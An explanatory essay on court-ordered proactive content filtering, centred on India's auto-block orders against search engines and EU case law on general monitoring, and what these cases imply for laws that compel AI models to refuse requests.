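# Court-ordered content filtering and what it shows about laws that make AI models refuse requests

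## What is a proactive filtering order, and what is a compelled refusal?

A proactive filtering order is a court order that requires a company to find and block content of a described kind without waiting for anyone to report a particular item. Courts have aimed such orders at intermediaries, the companies that carry, host or find other people's content, such as internet providers, platforms and search engines. India's Supreme Court, for instance, told search engines to "auto-block" prohibited searches, which meant automatically showing no results for them. The nearest equivalent for AI is a compelled refusal, which occurs when a model declines a request that a court order or a law, and not just the provider's own policy, requires it to decline. A court in Amsterdam has made such an order against Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Providers also choose to make their models refuse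 many other requests, using the same mechanisms.

### Injunctions, takedowns and category blocks

An injunction is a court order that directs a person or company to do or stop doing something. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, sorts the common types by timing. A temporary injunction is an emergency measure that a judge may grant without hearing the other side. A preliminary injunction keeps things as they are while the case runs, and a permanent one usually comes with the final judgment. A company that breaches an injunction normally pays money. If the breach is severe and wilful, the court may hold the company in civil contempt and devise a further order to force compliance.

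Traditionally, an injunction binds only the parties to the case. Courts have broadened injunctions because infringing websites move to new addresses. The Federal Judicial Center describes "dynamic" injunctions, which let a rights holder have new infringing websites blocked as they appear, and an Indian "dynamic-plus" version that protected cricket matches the claimant had yet to broadcast. These orders cover future websites and broadcasts, but they still protect one owner's identifiable property.

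Removal after notice requires much less of a company. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* describes the American system for copyright. The owner sends the service a notice that identifies the work and gives enough information to locate the infringing copy. The service promptly removes that copy and tells the user who posted it. The user may reply with a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The service must then restore the material after ten to fourteen business days, unless the owner has gone to court. Participation is voluntary, and services that take part are protected from damages for what their users post.

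A notice covers only one copy, and another user can post the same film an hour later. Many rights holders have therefore asked for "notice and staydown", under which the service must also keep further copies from appearing. The U.S. Copyright Office's May 2020 *Section 512 Report* quotes one proposal that would require a service, after notice of an infringement, to take reasonable measures against reposts by the same user and remove every infringing copy with the same identifying marks. The Office advised caution because it had little evidence from countries that had tried anything similar and judged that staydown would fundamentally change American policy on intermediary liability.

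Under notice and takedown, the complainant finds the item and alleges that it is unlawful. Under staydown, the complainant supplies an example and the company searches for matches. An order to block a category in advance gives the company only a description, such as "advertisements for X" or "sexual images of real people without their consent", so the company has to both find the material and judge it. Some European orders fall between staydown and category orders. They cover equivalent content, meaning material that is worded or made differently from an item already ruled unlawful but conveys essentially the same thing.

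### Where a block can sit

What a company can block depends on which part of a web page's delivery it controls. *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (Barnes, Cooper and colleagues, 2016), an Internet Architecture Board document, divides that delivery among the machines at either end, the networks between them, and the naming services that help one machine find another. Anyone who wants to block content usually controls only one or two of these.

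In the crudest method, an internet provider drops all traffic to a network address, the number that identifies a server. Unrelated sites often share a server, so this blocks them too. The Internet Society's *Perspectives on Internet Content Blocking* (2025) gives the example of a pirate streaming site and a small online shop at one address.

A domain-name block works a step earlier than an address block, at the lookup that turns a name such as example.com into a network address. In *SAC127*, a briefing on the technique, Aaron (2026) lists three ways to do it. The machine that performs the lookup can report that the name does not exist, return the address of a different site, or ignore the query. A domain block can target one site without blocking others on the same server, but it affects everything under the name, including email, and cannot block just one unlawful post on a large platform.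 Neither an address block nor a domain block removes anything from the internet.

Blocking by page is more precise, because the filter compares the full web address of each request with a list. Internet providers can mostly no longer use this method, because HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, hides the page's address from them. The provider can tell which server a customer is contacting but not which page. It must then either block more broadly or pose as the destination and break the encryption. Barnes and colleagues point out that breaking the encryption weakens the security of everyone the provider serves. A search engine or a host can still block individual pages of its own.

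A search engine can also filter by search term, withholding results when the words a user types match a list. The words carry little information about the user's purpose, since a student writing an essay on an illegal trade and a customer of that trade may type the same phrase. A search for a synonym missing from the list still returns results.

Platforms that host files often use fingerprints, short codes that a program computes from a file. The strict kind, called a hash, changes with the smallest edit, so a match is good evidence that two files are identical, but a slightly altered copy goes undetected. Looser fingerprints tolerate some editing but produce some false matches. Fingerprints find only material that someone has already added to the database. They also can't establish whether the uploader has a licence, or whether the copying is fair use, the American exception for purposes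 such as criticism and news reporting. Opponents of staydown raised these licensing and fair use problems with the U.S. Copyright Office. Some rights holders offered to limit filtering to full-length copies, but a technology trade association answered that even a full-length copy can be fair use.

A filter has to assess meaning to catch material that nobody has catalogued. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that scores how likely an item is to belong to a category and blocks it if the score is above a set threshold. A classifier can catch a paraphrase that a word list would miss, but its score is an estimate, and the meaning of a passage often depends on facts outside it, such as whether the writer is making a threat or reporting one.

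Barnes and colleagues warn that narrower targeting may be more complex, less efficient or easier to circumvent than broader targeting, so this sequence is not necessarily steady progress.

### How a model comes to refuse

"Guardrails" are the measures a provider uses to stop a model producing certain outputs. They come in layers, of which training is the deepest. After a model has learned from a large body of data, the developer trains it further so that it tends to follow the developer's rules, including rules on what to decline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's most capable models, describes refusal as something the model learns, with classifiers as an additional safeguard. A trained refusal is a tendency spread through the model's parameters, so changing it is harder than deleting a line from a blocklist. The developer generally has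 to train the model again, which may disturb other answers.

Written instructions are easier to alter. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) defines the company's Model Spec as a "written set of rules, values, and behavioral expectations" for its models. OpenAI wants the models to follow a chain of command that includes this document and the applicable instructions of the company, developers who build on its models, and users. Providers also write a system prompt, a text the model receives before the user's conversation, which they can revise without retraining the model. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported that changes to a system prompt largely addressed weaknesses in how two models responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm.

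Classifiers add a check on top of the model's own behaviour. One may score the request before the model answers, and another may score the answer as the model produces it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's "exchange" classifier, which assesses the answer together with the request, since a passage that looks harmless alone may be harmful as a reply to a particular question. Running an accurate classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so in one version of the system, one that needed less screened everything and passed about a tenth of it to a more accurate classifier, which decided whether to refuse.

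Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how staff define the category of content that such a classifier detects. They write a "constitution", a set of rules on which content is in scope and which is allowed. They use it to build training examples, then train and test the classifier. When the biology classifier fires, a less capable model, Opus 5, takes over from Fable 5. The user may therefore still get an answer after a request is blocked, whereas people who try to visit a blocked website are rarely offered a substitute.

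The simplest method is a fixed word list. A program searches the request or the output for the listed strings and stops the exchange when it finds one, whatever the sentence means.

Providers can vary all of this by user. OpenAI applies stricter limits on sexual content, age-restricted goods and several other subjects for people it knows or predicts to be under 18, and it has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A provider could also set limits by country, based on the user's apparent location, as website blocks commonly do. It can also release the same model under different rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards.

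Several of these methods are older filters applied to AI models. A word list treats a prompt much as a search-term block treats a query, and a country limit is ordinary geographic blocking. An output classifier resembles the meaning-based filters that platforms run on users' posts, except that it checks text generated on request. Because the text is generated on request, lists of addresses, domains and pages are of little use for filtering it, and fingerprints help only when the model reproduces something already on file. Trained refusal has no real counterpart among the older methods, because training changes the system that would have produced the content, whereas a network filter leaves the content in place and obstructs access to it.

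Anthropic and OpenAI present the measures just described as their own policy. Anthropic set its own limits on biology requests and later changed them to allow more. A provider under a compelled refusal has less room to do that, because any loosening might violate the legal requirement.

### Two kinds of error

Any filter, old or new, can go wrong in two directions.

| | The filter blocks it | The filter lets it through |
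|---|---|---|
| **It should be blocked** | Correct block | Under-blocking (a false negative) |
| **It should not be blocked** | Over-blocking (a false positive); in a model, a false refusal | Correct pass |

"Should" here means that the order or law covers the item. Whether the rule itself is wise is a separate matter.

With a classifier, the balance between the two errors depends on the threshold. Suppose the classifier gives each request a score *s* between 0 and 1, and the provider blocks the request if *s* is at least *t*. The over-blocking rate is the share of permitted requests that score at least *t*, and the under-blocking rate is the share of banned requests that score below *t*. If the provider lowers *t*, it blocks more requests. Some of these are banned, so under-blocking falls, but others are permitted, because the scores of the two groups overlap, so over-blocking rises. Raising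 *t* does the reverse. To reduce both errors, the provider needs a classifier that separates the two groups better.

Anthropic's published work contains both kinds of change. Cunningham and colleagues first chose an acceptable refusal rate, setting thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot exchanges. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation. It also held up better in testing, which a higher threshold alone would not have achieved. With Fable 5, Anthropic began with a deliberately wide "safety margin" and blocked almost all biology queries, including many that were very likely harmless. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier and moved the boundary. Biology-related fallbacks then fell by about 85% in its tests, though this figure doesn't measure the share of dangerous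 requests that now pass.

When banned requests are rare, even a classifier with a low error rate can block mostly lawful ones. Suppose 100 of a million requests fall within a ban. A classifier that catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest will stop about 1,000 lawful requests, so more than nine in ten of its blocks will be errors.

The law seldom treats the two errors equally. A company that lets banned material through may be in breach of an injunction, while a user who loses lawful material often has no comparable remedy and may never learn of the block. Companies arguing against staydown told the U.S. Copyright Office that services would have "a strong incentive to err on the side of removing content". They had an interest in saying so, but their reasoning applies to any threshold a company sets under threat of penalty.

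Three questions therefore apply to each order and each law: what lawful material people lost, who got round the block and how easily, and whether the company could carry out the order at all. The answer to the third depends only partly on the error rates. For example, an internet provider told to block a single page of an encrypted site cannot comply by choosing a better threshold, because it cannot see which page a customer has requested.

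## What happened when India's Supreme Court told search engines to block a subject?

Between January 2015 and December 2017, India's Supreme Court tried to make Google, Microsoft and Yahoo keep information about how to find out or choose the sex of a child before birth out of their search engines. Its orders first covered paid advertisements and later grew to cover anything that broke the "letter and spirit" of a statute. The judges finally sent the parties to a committee to look for a technical solution. *Dr. Sabu Mathew George Versus Union of India and others*, the final judgment of 13 December 2017, reproduces the main orders and much of the argument about them.

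### A ban on advertising

The case grew out of a preference for sons. Once ultrasound could reveal the sex of a foetus, some Indian families used it to abort girls, and the ratio of girls to boys fell. Parliament responded with a 1994 statute, now called the Pre-conception and Pre-natal Diagnostic Techniques (Prohibition of Sex Selection) Act. Section 22 forbids any person or organisation from publishing advertisements, on the internet or elsewhere, about determining a foetus's sex or selecting a child's sex. Offenders face up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 10,000 rupees. When a company commits the offence, section 26 also makes the people in charge of its business liable, unless they prove that they did not know of the offence or took all due care to prevent it.

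Section 22 defines "advertisement" loosely, to include internet advertising and any "notice, circular, label, wrapper or any other document". Read literally, that could cover almost any web page on the subject. But an advertisement ordinarily promotes a product or service, and labels and wrappers come from sellers. The parties argued over these two readings for most of the case.

The Act's preamble also provides for prenatal tests that detect genetic and chromosomal abnormalities, metabolic disorders, certain congenital malformations and sex-linked disorders. Registered institutions may carry out these tests under set conditions, and for a sex-linked disease the sex of the foetus is medically relevant. Indian doctors and patients therefore have lawful reasons to look up prenatal diagnosis.

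Sabu Mathew George, a public health specialist who campaigns against the abortion of female foetuses, filed the petition in 2008. He asked the Court to have the government block websites that promoted sex selection. He also asked it to make the three companies stop all promotion of sex selection and post the Court's directions on their front pages, and he wanted a monitoring committee that included members of civil society. By 2009 activists were telling the news agency IPS that it was impossible to stop online advertisements for sex selection.

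On 28 January 2015 the Supreme Court of India made an interim order in *Sabu Mathew George vs Union Of India And Ors* (2015). The government's lawyer had listed twenty key phrases and said that the government could block the material if the search companies supplied the web and network addresses. Alternatively, he said, the companies could filter it themselves, since they controlled their own algorithms. The judges postponed a decision on this proposal and, for the time being, told the companies not to carry or sponsor any advertisement that violated section 22, to withdraw existing ones at once, and to publish the order on their policy and terms-of-service pages.

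A search company can carry out an order like this more easily than most companies, because it sells the advertising space, knows who bought it and can check the text before anyone sees it. Some advertisements still got through. *Technology driving rise in abortions of girls in India* (2015), a New Scientist report published the following month, describes two searches made in India. "Ultrasound Delhi" brought up many advertisements for small clinics. None mentioned sex determination, though many used pictures of babies. "Ivf boy Dubai" brought up foreign clinics that offered fetal sex tests and babies of the desired sex. Google told the magazine that it did not allow advertisements for either practice in India. Two searches can't show how common such results were, but the Dubai results appear to be what the order prohibited.

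### The auto-block order

In July 2016, the Court told the government to meet the three companies, the Indian news site Scroll reported. Officials sent the companies seven questions before the meeting, and the judges copied the answers into their next order, *Sabu Mathew George v. Union of India & Ors* (2016), dated 19 September.

All three companies agreed to show a warning above the results when someone in India searched for the subject, and to remove related phrases from autocomplete, the feature that suggests how to finish a query. They refused to put the 2015 order on their home pages. Google and Microsoft said they would keep out advertisements but argued that section 22 did not cover "organic" results, the unpaid ones that a search engine's ranking produces.

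Their promises had geographical limits too. Google would change suggestions only on its local domain, and Yahoo India took responsibility only for in.yahoo.com. Yahoo India pointed out that a separate American company ran Yahoo.com and that DuckDuckGo, another American search engine, was independent of both. An Indian user could reach Yahoo.com or DuckDuckGo by typing its address.

The government's lawyer told the Court that the companies had to go much further and develop a technique that would work "the moment any advertisement or search is introduced into the system", so that nobody could see anything the Act prohibited. He called this "auto block". He also produced a "proposed list of words", which he had received that day. A search for anything on the list would bring up a warning and no results.

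The companies' lawyers replied that if someone reached prohibited material using other words, they would block that too, but only after someone reported it. The judges rejected this condition and held that the companies had to apply the "doctrine of auto block" within a reasonable time, using an in-house method. This made the case one about proactive filtering. The companies now had a definite list of phrases and a further duty to catch whatever the list missed. The Court gave no test for that further duty except the statute.

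It is unclear how much the companies then blocked. Google said in its answers that it had already blocked an earlier version of the list, Microsoft agreed to do so, and Yahoo referred to autocomplete in its promise. Since Google and Microsoft denied that section 22 covered organic results, they may have been referring only to advertisements and suggestions. But Scroll reported after the hearing that searches for any of 22 keywords would return no results.

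### Forty-two phrases

Twenty of the 42 entries on the proposed list repeat the government's list of January 2015. The other 22 are new, which may explain the number in Scroll's report. The table groups the entries and gives an example for each group of a lawful search that could contain one of the phrases.

| Phrases | Entries | A lawful search they could stop |
|---|---|---|
| "Gender selection", "baby gender selection", "prenatal sex selection" and "prenatal sex determination", each alone and with "kits", "service", "clinics" or "technique" | 20 | A demographer looking for studies of prenatal sex selection |
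| "Sex selection" followed by one of nine words, such as "procedure", "test" or "conduct" | 9 | A law student checking which sex selection procedures the Act bans |
| Longer phrases about prenatal tests, scans or procedures for selecting sex | 5 | A journalist reporting on the misuse of ultrasound |
| "Sex determination using" a scanner, machines or equipment | 3 | A forensic scientist working out the sex of a skeleton |
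| "Scientific sex determination and sex selection" | 1 | A historian of the practice |
| "Prenatal diagnostic", "prenatal conception test", "gender test" and "early gender test" | 4 | A pregnant woman whose doctor has recommended a test for a genetic disorder |

The last group is the worst. "Prenatal diagnostic" names the entire field of medicine that the Act regulates and, within limits, permits. The phrase is also in the Act's title, so a filter that ignored the hyphen in "Pre-natal" would stop people from looking up the law. "Gender test" need not refer to pregnancy and could equally appear in a question about the rules for female athletes.

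The order does not specify how a search engine should compare a query with the list. If the filter blocks every query that contains a listed phrase, twenty of the entries are redundant because a shorter entry already covers them, as "gender selection" covers "baby gender selection kits". This method also over-blocks the most, since the entry "prenatal diagnostic" would block a search for "prenatal diagnostic test for Down's syndrome". If the filter blocks only queries identical to an entry, the Down's syndrome search gets through, but so does the singular "gender selection clinic". The many near-duplicates would make more sense under this second method, though the drafters may not have considered the question.

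Under either method, the list misses the customers it was meant for. Phrases such as "sex selection administration" and "sex selection conduct" use legal language that few couples would type. The list has no terms in Hindi or any other Indian language, and it omits "boy or girl" and "how to have a son". It would not have blocked "ivf boy Dubai" either. Google had warned the government that the blocked terms had a vast number of permutations and that the list would need continual review.

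### A complaints office and in-house experts

On 16 November 2016, while the argument about section 22 continued, the Court added a second way to get search results removed. It ordered the government to set up a "nodal agency", a single office to which anyone could report offending results, and to advertise it on television and radio and in newspapers. The agency would pass each report to the search engine, which had 36 hours to delete the item. The health ministry soon gave the Court an email address for complaints and the names of two medical officers who would handle them.

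This resembled notice and takedown but covered far more than a copyright notice does. Members of the public could report anything that resembled an advertisement or had "any impact in identifying a boy or a girl". A medical page that explains when a scan can show the sex of a foetus might fit those words. The order also gave the publisher of a deleted page no way to object. Legally India's *Roundup of Sabu Mathew George vs. Union of India*, by researchers at the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, compares the arrangement with India's ordinary blocking rules, under which a committee reviews each request. The nodal agency had no such step, and its deadline was twelve hours shorter. *Sabu Mathew George vs. Union of India*, an entry in Stanford University's map of internet liability law (WILMap), lists the same fault.

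The government, meanwhile, said that section 22 was "very wide", went beyond commercial advertising and covered any message that led to the determination or selection of sex by any means. The Supreme Court of India later reproduced this passage in its final judgment as an order of November 2016. But the wording reads like a ministry's affidavit, since it describes one ministry's concerns and what another had promised to do. The lawyers were also still disputing the point three months later, which suggests the judges had not settled it.

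That dispute took up much of the hearing on 16 February 2017. *The Supreme Court hears Sabu Mathew George v. Union of India*, by the Centre for Communication Governance in Legally India, sets out the arguments. George's lawyer wanted the companies to remove any result, paid or not, that might lead couples to choose a sex-selective abortion. The government's lawyer agreed that the judges should interpret "advertisement" in light of the Act's purpose. Google and Yahoo answered that Parliament had banned advertisements and had never intended to remove general results that people use for information and research. Microsoft proposed a middle course, which was to judge a page by whether it aimed to solicit sex-selective abortions.

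Microsoft's test is the most attractive of these. It would cover a clinic's advertisement disguised as an article but not an academic paper. But it requires someone to judge the purpose of each page, which keyword filtering cannot do.

Google had argued in an affidavit that banning an act does not deprive everyone of "any form of information about the subject", and that treating the ban that way would violate the right to know under Article 19(1)(a) of India's constitution. It noted that the law also bans murder, rape and killing people with bombs, yet information about all of them is plentiful online and offline. The government's lawyer said that this argument contravened the letter and spirit of section 22. Google's lawyer then assured the judges that the company intended no disrespect and promised another affidavit to clarify its position. Google's general point is sound, but it doesn't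 settle the case, because Parliament had banned a kind of communication as well as the act. The argument is much stronger for research and news reports than for a clinic's sales page.

The companies also relied on *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, in which the Supreme Court had held that intermediaries need to remove content only after a court order or a government notification. Auto-block required them to act without either. The judges suggested that the earlier case was different because it concerned a criminal offence, but that distinction is weak because section 22 also creates one.

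George's lawyer then showed the companies' lawyers websites that were still tempting people to try for a boy. Microsoft's lawyer replied vehemently that the material could not be a violation because it did not fall within the proposed list of words. The judges had said five months earlier that the companies' duty went beyond the list. But once a list exists, a company has a strong reason to treat it as its whole duty, because it can prove that it complied with the list.

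The judges responded by widening the duty again. Each company had to appoint an "In-House Expert Body", which would delete "on its own understanding" anything that violated the letter and spirit of section 22. If in doubt, the experts had to ask the nodal agency and follow its advice. The companies had asked what the law covered, and the Court in effect told them to decide for themselves. Their lawyers had warned that this might expose them to lawsuits from authors and researchers whose work they removed by mistake. Removing too little was a larger risk, since it could breach a Supreme Court order and possibly a criminal statute.

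Four days later, the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected in its *Statement of concern on the Sabu Mathew George Case* (2017). It accused the Court of undermining free expression online and urged it not to "auto-block" speech. The entry *Sabu Mathew George v. Union of India* in CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, is also critical. It describes the February order as contrary to *Shreya Singhal* and keyword blocking as flawed.

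### "Medical Tourism In India"

On 13 April 2017 George's lawyer gave the judges another example, a search for "Medical Tourism In India" that returned a page discussing "gender determination" in India. The companies' lawyers replied that nothing in the query violated section 22, that the page's author had used the offending words, and that the government's nodal officer could have the page blocked.

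Both sides had a point, since the page may well have broken the law and the query was innocent. Many people who type it want a heart operation or dental work. If a search engine blocked the phrase, those people would lose all their results because of one page, which would still come up for other queries. Adding more words to the list could not solve this, because the problem was in the page.

The alternative is to examine the pages, which is difficult. A program could search them for the forbidden phrases, but the Supreme Court's judgment contains all 42, as do many news reports about the case. To distinguish a clinic's offer from a warning against such clinics, the company would need a classifier or a human reader. Word lists have the same weakness in AI, which came up in the Ultraman case in China.

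The judges settled the argument by recording the companies' promises not to sponsor advertisements covered by section 22 and to block any offending material that a nodal officer reported to them. The Supreme Court of India added that anyone was entitled to search for "Medical Tourism In India" as long as the content did not defeat section 22, and that nobody should infer that the right to information had been curtailed. Accepting a promise to act on notice was a considerable retreat from September 2016, when the judges had refused to let the companies wait for it. But they did not withdraw the auto-block order or dissolve the expert bodies, so the companies still had both duties.

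### How the case ended

Few people seem to have complained to the agency. The Centre for Communication Governance reported in Legally India (*An update on Sabu Mathew George vs. Union of India*) that, at a hearing on 5 September 2017, the companies' side said Microsoft had received one complaint over the previous few months and Yahoo none. The report gives no figure for Google. The companies' side took the low numbers as evidence that nothing stronger was needed, while George's lawyer wanted the agency to look for violations on its own initiative. The numbers are consistent with both positions, since they could mean that little offending material remained or that hardly anyone knew where to report it.

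At the final hearing, on 13 December, George's lawyer argued that the agency had failed to stop offending material and that the companies could remove it but were deliberately not doing so. His best evidence was an earlier Google statement about its advertising business. In 2014 Google had rejected more than 428 million advertisements, including over seven million from unaccredited pharmacies. It rejected most before anyone saw them, and its own systems found the vast majority without outside complaints. The lawyer argued that a company able to do this could also find a few pages about sex selection.

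Google's lawyer answered that some of the paragraphs George's side relied on were irrelevant because they did not relate to paid advertisements. The figures for rejected advertisements do, so they prove less about ordinary search results. An advertiser submits the text for approval, has agreed to Google's rules and has an account that Google can suspend. None of this applies to the publisher of an ordinary web page, who may not know that Google has indexed it. Yahoo's lawyer added that the people who produce such material can combine words in endless ways, which a search engine would find very hard to remove. George's evidence therefore shows that the companies could police advertisements proactively, which they had already agreed to do, but it supports him much less on ordinary search results.

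The judges sided with neither party, telling the companies that the law obliged them "to find solutions" if prohibited material appeared, but they said they had no opinion on what the solution should be. The nodal agency and an expert committee were to meet within six weeks, with George's lawyers and the companies present, and every suggestion had to be in writing. The Court then closed the case, leaving George free to file a new petition if he had further grievances. After more than nine years, it had not decided whether section 22 covered organic results.

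### What changed for users and families

Nobody appears to have measured what Indian users saw before and after the orders. A simple test would have been to run the 42 phrases and some innocent medical queries from an Indian connection and a foreign one, then compare the results. The available evidence is the New Scientist searches, which came before auto-block, the press report that searches would return nothing, and the pages that George's lawyers showed in court. It shows that some offending material remained in 2017, but not how much had gone.

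There is also no count of what researchers, clinicians and patients lost. WILMap's warning that auto-block could hide lawful information about reproductive rights and sexual health is a reasonable prediction based on the breadth of the list, but no documented case of a doctor or scholar cut off from a source has emerged. The loss may have been small if the companies applied the list only to advertisements and autocomplete, but if they applied it to search results, users may not have known what they were missing.

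The effect on sex selection is just as uncertain. Shrivastava (2026) reports in *'Patriarchal Preference For Male Child Continues'* that the Supreme Court noted in June 2026 that the sex ratio had improved but sex selection continued. The orders to search engines, government schemes and prosecutions of clinics were among many influences on that ratio, and no study has separated their effects.

The orders may not have achieved much, because much of the trade does not depend on search engines. *Online tech sales fuel sex-selective abortions in India*, a 2026 investigation by Mishra and Jain for the news site SciDev.Net, found that brokers connected families with doctors who performed illegal scans. One doctor told a patient to pray for a report in blue ink, which meant a boy. Another wrote "100 per cent" on a woman's hand. A test could cost from 10,000 to 250,000 rupees, while the maximum fine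 for a first offence was 10,000. Cheap portable scanners were on sale online, and a search for a second-hand ultrasound machine contains none of the 42 phrases. George told the reporters that couples often travelled to other states to avoid detection.

Conventional enforcement was also weak. Mishra and Jain cite a parliamentary committee that in 2022 counted 3,158 court cases under the Act in 25 years and only 617 convictions. Eighteen states had no cases. A family that knew a broker could still get a test regardless of what the search engines hid, and the doctor ran little risk of punishment.

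### Since 2017

The expert committee met on 24 January 2018, the last day of the six weeks the judges had allowed. A junior health minister described the meeting to parliament in the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Pre-Natal Sex Determination* (2018). The committee, which included officials from several ministries, called in the three companies to discuss strengthening their "in-house mechanisms for auto-blocking". The minister gave no figures for complaints or removals and described no agreed technique. No later report on compliance seems to be public, and George does not appear to have filed the new petition the Court had invited.

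The Supreme Court has continued to decide cases about the Act, including two in 2026 that did not concern search engines. In August it ruled that designated authorities, not the police, must investigate offences under the Act, according to Business Standard's *Police can't probe PCPNDT Act offences, designated authorities must* (2026). In November it closed a 2006 petition on the Act's general enforcement, according to Anjum's *Supreme Court Disposes Of 2006 Plea Seeking Better Implementation Of PC&PNDT Act* (2026).

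India has meanwhile imposed new duties on online companies, including 2026 rules on synthetic content. The Supreme Court has also considered filtering again, this time for images of child sexual abuse. Its order of 15 October 2026 in *Just Rights For Children Alliance vs S. Harish* calls for a national database of file fingerprints and web addresses that companies can match material against. The order treats material of known and unknown origin differently, and it covers notice, complaints and other safeguards at length. The database would give companies specific files and pages to look for, unlike the 42 phrases and the instruction to respect the spirit of the law that companies had in George's case.

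## How exactly must a court say what is to be filtered?

A court can tell a company what to filter in four main ways, each leaving the company more to decide than the last. It can list a specific item, such as a photograph or a web page. It can also cover identical copies, whoever posts them. It can include equivalent content, which makes the same point in different words. Or it can name only a category, such as terrorist propaganda, and leave the company to work out what belongs to it. India's Supreme Court used a word list and a category together.

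The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, has been deciding since 2011 how far along this scale a judge may go. It starts from the ban on general monitoring, which stops states from making intermediaries watch everything their users post or send. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court has since taken a different approach, judging a company by its whole system rather than by single items.

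### Nine photographs

In 2008 the British newspaper News of the World published secretly taken photographs of a sexual encounter involving Max Mosley, then the head of motor racing's governing body. An English judge awarded Mosley £60,000 for the breach of privacy, but by then the pictures had spread across the internet. Google removed hundreds of copies from its search results as Mosley reported them. He wanted Google to find the rest itself, so he sued the company in several countries.

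Mosley won his case against Google in Paris in November 2013. Google had two months to start keeping nine identified pictures out of its image search results and had to keep them out for five years, according to WILMap's *French Court Forces Google to Proactively Block Photographs of Sexual Escapade* (2013). Index on Censorship's *French court orders Google to filter Mosley photos* (2013) reports that he received one euro in damages. Rupp's *LG Hamburg Orders Google to Filter Search Results* (2014) reports that a Hamburg court made a similar order about six photographs on 24 January 2014. That order applied to google.de and carried a fine of up to 250,000 euros per case, according to The New Daily's *Google must wipe ex-F1 boss orgy photos* (2014). A year later, a London judge let a third claim go ahead, according to Brett Wilson's *High Court dismisses application by Google to strike out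 Mosley claim* (2015).

These orders start from a list but already cover copies, including altered ones. The Paris judges thought this was feasible because fingerprinting programs such as PhotoDNA can recognise a picture after someone has edited it. Daphne Keller, then a Google lawyer, replied for the company that its existing removal process was effective. She later became a leading academic critic of filtering orders.

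WILMap objects that the software cannot assess a picture's context, so it might block news coverage of the affair. The Paris court set this concern aside because several courts had already found the pictures unlawful. Its answer is fairly convincing for these photographs, because they invade Mosley's privacy on almost any page and a newspaper can report the case without printing them. It would be much less convincing for a sentence, which may be libellous in one article and a necessary quotation in another.

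### A catalogue of songs

A definite list of what to filter is not always enough. A Brussels court ordered the internet provider Scarlet to stop its customers from using file-sharing networks to exchange works in the catalogue of SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties for composers and other authors. On appeal, the Belgian judges asked the CJEU whether EU law allowed such an order.

In *Scarlet v SABAM* (2011), the CJEU began by noting that the filter would require Scarlet to pick out file-sharing traffic from everything its customers sent, recognise the files that contained SABAM's music, decide which of them people were sharing unlawfully, and block those. Scarlet would therefore have to actively observe all its customers' communications, which was general monitoring.

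The judges then weighed copyright, which is protected but not absolute, against Scarlet's freedom to run its business and its customers' rights to data protection and to send and receive information. Scarlet would have had to pay for a complicated system with no end date. The filter might also fail to distinguish lawful files from unlawful ones, because copyright exceptions differ between countries, some works are out of copyright, and some authors give their music away. The CJEU concluded that the order did not strike a fair balance.

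In *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), the court applied the same reasoning and reached the same result for a social network, which stores what its users post and can inspect it more easily than an internet provider can. The objection therefore did not depend on where the filter was installed.

Neither judgment explains very well what separates SABAM's catalogue from Mosley's nine pictures. A program looking for nine pictures also has to examine every picture that might match. If general monitoring means looking at everything, the Paris order fails too. In later cases, the CJEU mostly avoids this difficulty by focusing on what the company has to decide about the material more than on how much it has to scan.

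### The same message in other words

This change came from an Austrian case. In 2016 a Facebook user shared a news article about the Greens and added a comment calling Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who led the party in parliament, a "corrupt oaf". A Vienna court ordered Facebook to stop publishing her picture with those allegations or with words of equivalent meaning. Austria's Supreme Court asked the CJEU how far such an order could go.

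The e-Commerce Directive, the EU's 2000 law on online services, bans general monitoring but allows monitoring in a specific case. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), the CJEU held that a specific case exists once a court has examined a particular piece of content and declared it illegal. Other users can easily repost such content, so that court may order the platform to remove identical copies, whoever uploads them.

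The CJEU also allowed orders against equivalent content, meaning posts that convey essentially the same message but are "worded slightly differently". It reasoned that a defamatory comment is illegal because of its message, and anyone can change a word while keeping the message. If an order covered only exact copies, the victim would have to sue again for every rewording.

The judges required the order to specify what to look for, including the name of the person, the circumstances of the original violation and content equivalent to what the court condemned. Any difference in wording must be small enough that the platform need not make an "independent assessment" of the post. They thought the burden on the platform would then not be excessive, because it could leave the search to automated tools.

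Keller has objected that such tools cannot judge equivalence without context. A program can find "corrupt oaf" next to Glawischnig-Piesczek's name, but it cannot reliably tell whether the writer is insulting her, reporting the lawsuit, joking about it or defending her. If employees check every match, the platform is making the assessments that the CJEU said it need not make. If nobody checks, the platform removes lawful posts by people who were not in court to argue against the order.

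The CJEU mainly answers by pointing to the victim, who would otherwise have to find and report each variant for as long as people kept posting them. A second answer is that the required elements narrow the search considerably. Few posts combine one politician's name with one accusation, so even a crude filter would not remove much. This second answer works well for an obscure insult but poorly for a famous case, because many of the posts repeating the words will be about the case.

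Software has also improved a great deal since 2019. A current language model can usually distinguish a quotation from an accusation, which weakens Keller's technical point. But the model does this by interpreting the post, and the judgment does not settle whether a platform that has to run such a model is making an independent assessment. The CJEU seems to have had simpler search tools in mind. If a model's interpretation does count as an independent assessment, better software would help platforms find more equivalent content but would not entitle courts to order them to look for it.

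### Uploads that might be lawful

A harder version of the question arose under Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Article 17 makes large content-sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads unless they make their best efforts to license the works, to block works that rights holders have identified, and to keep removed copies from returning. Poland asked the CJEU to annul the blocking duties, arguing that platforms could comply only by filtering uploads automatically, which would restrict free expression.

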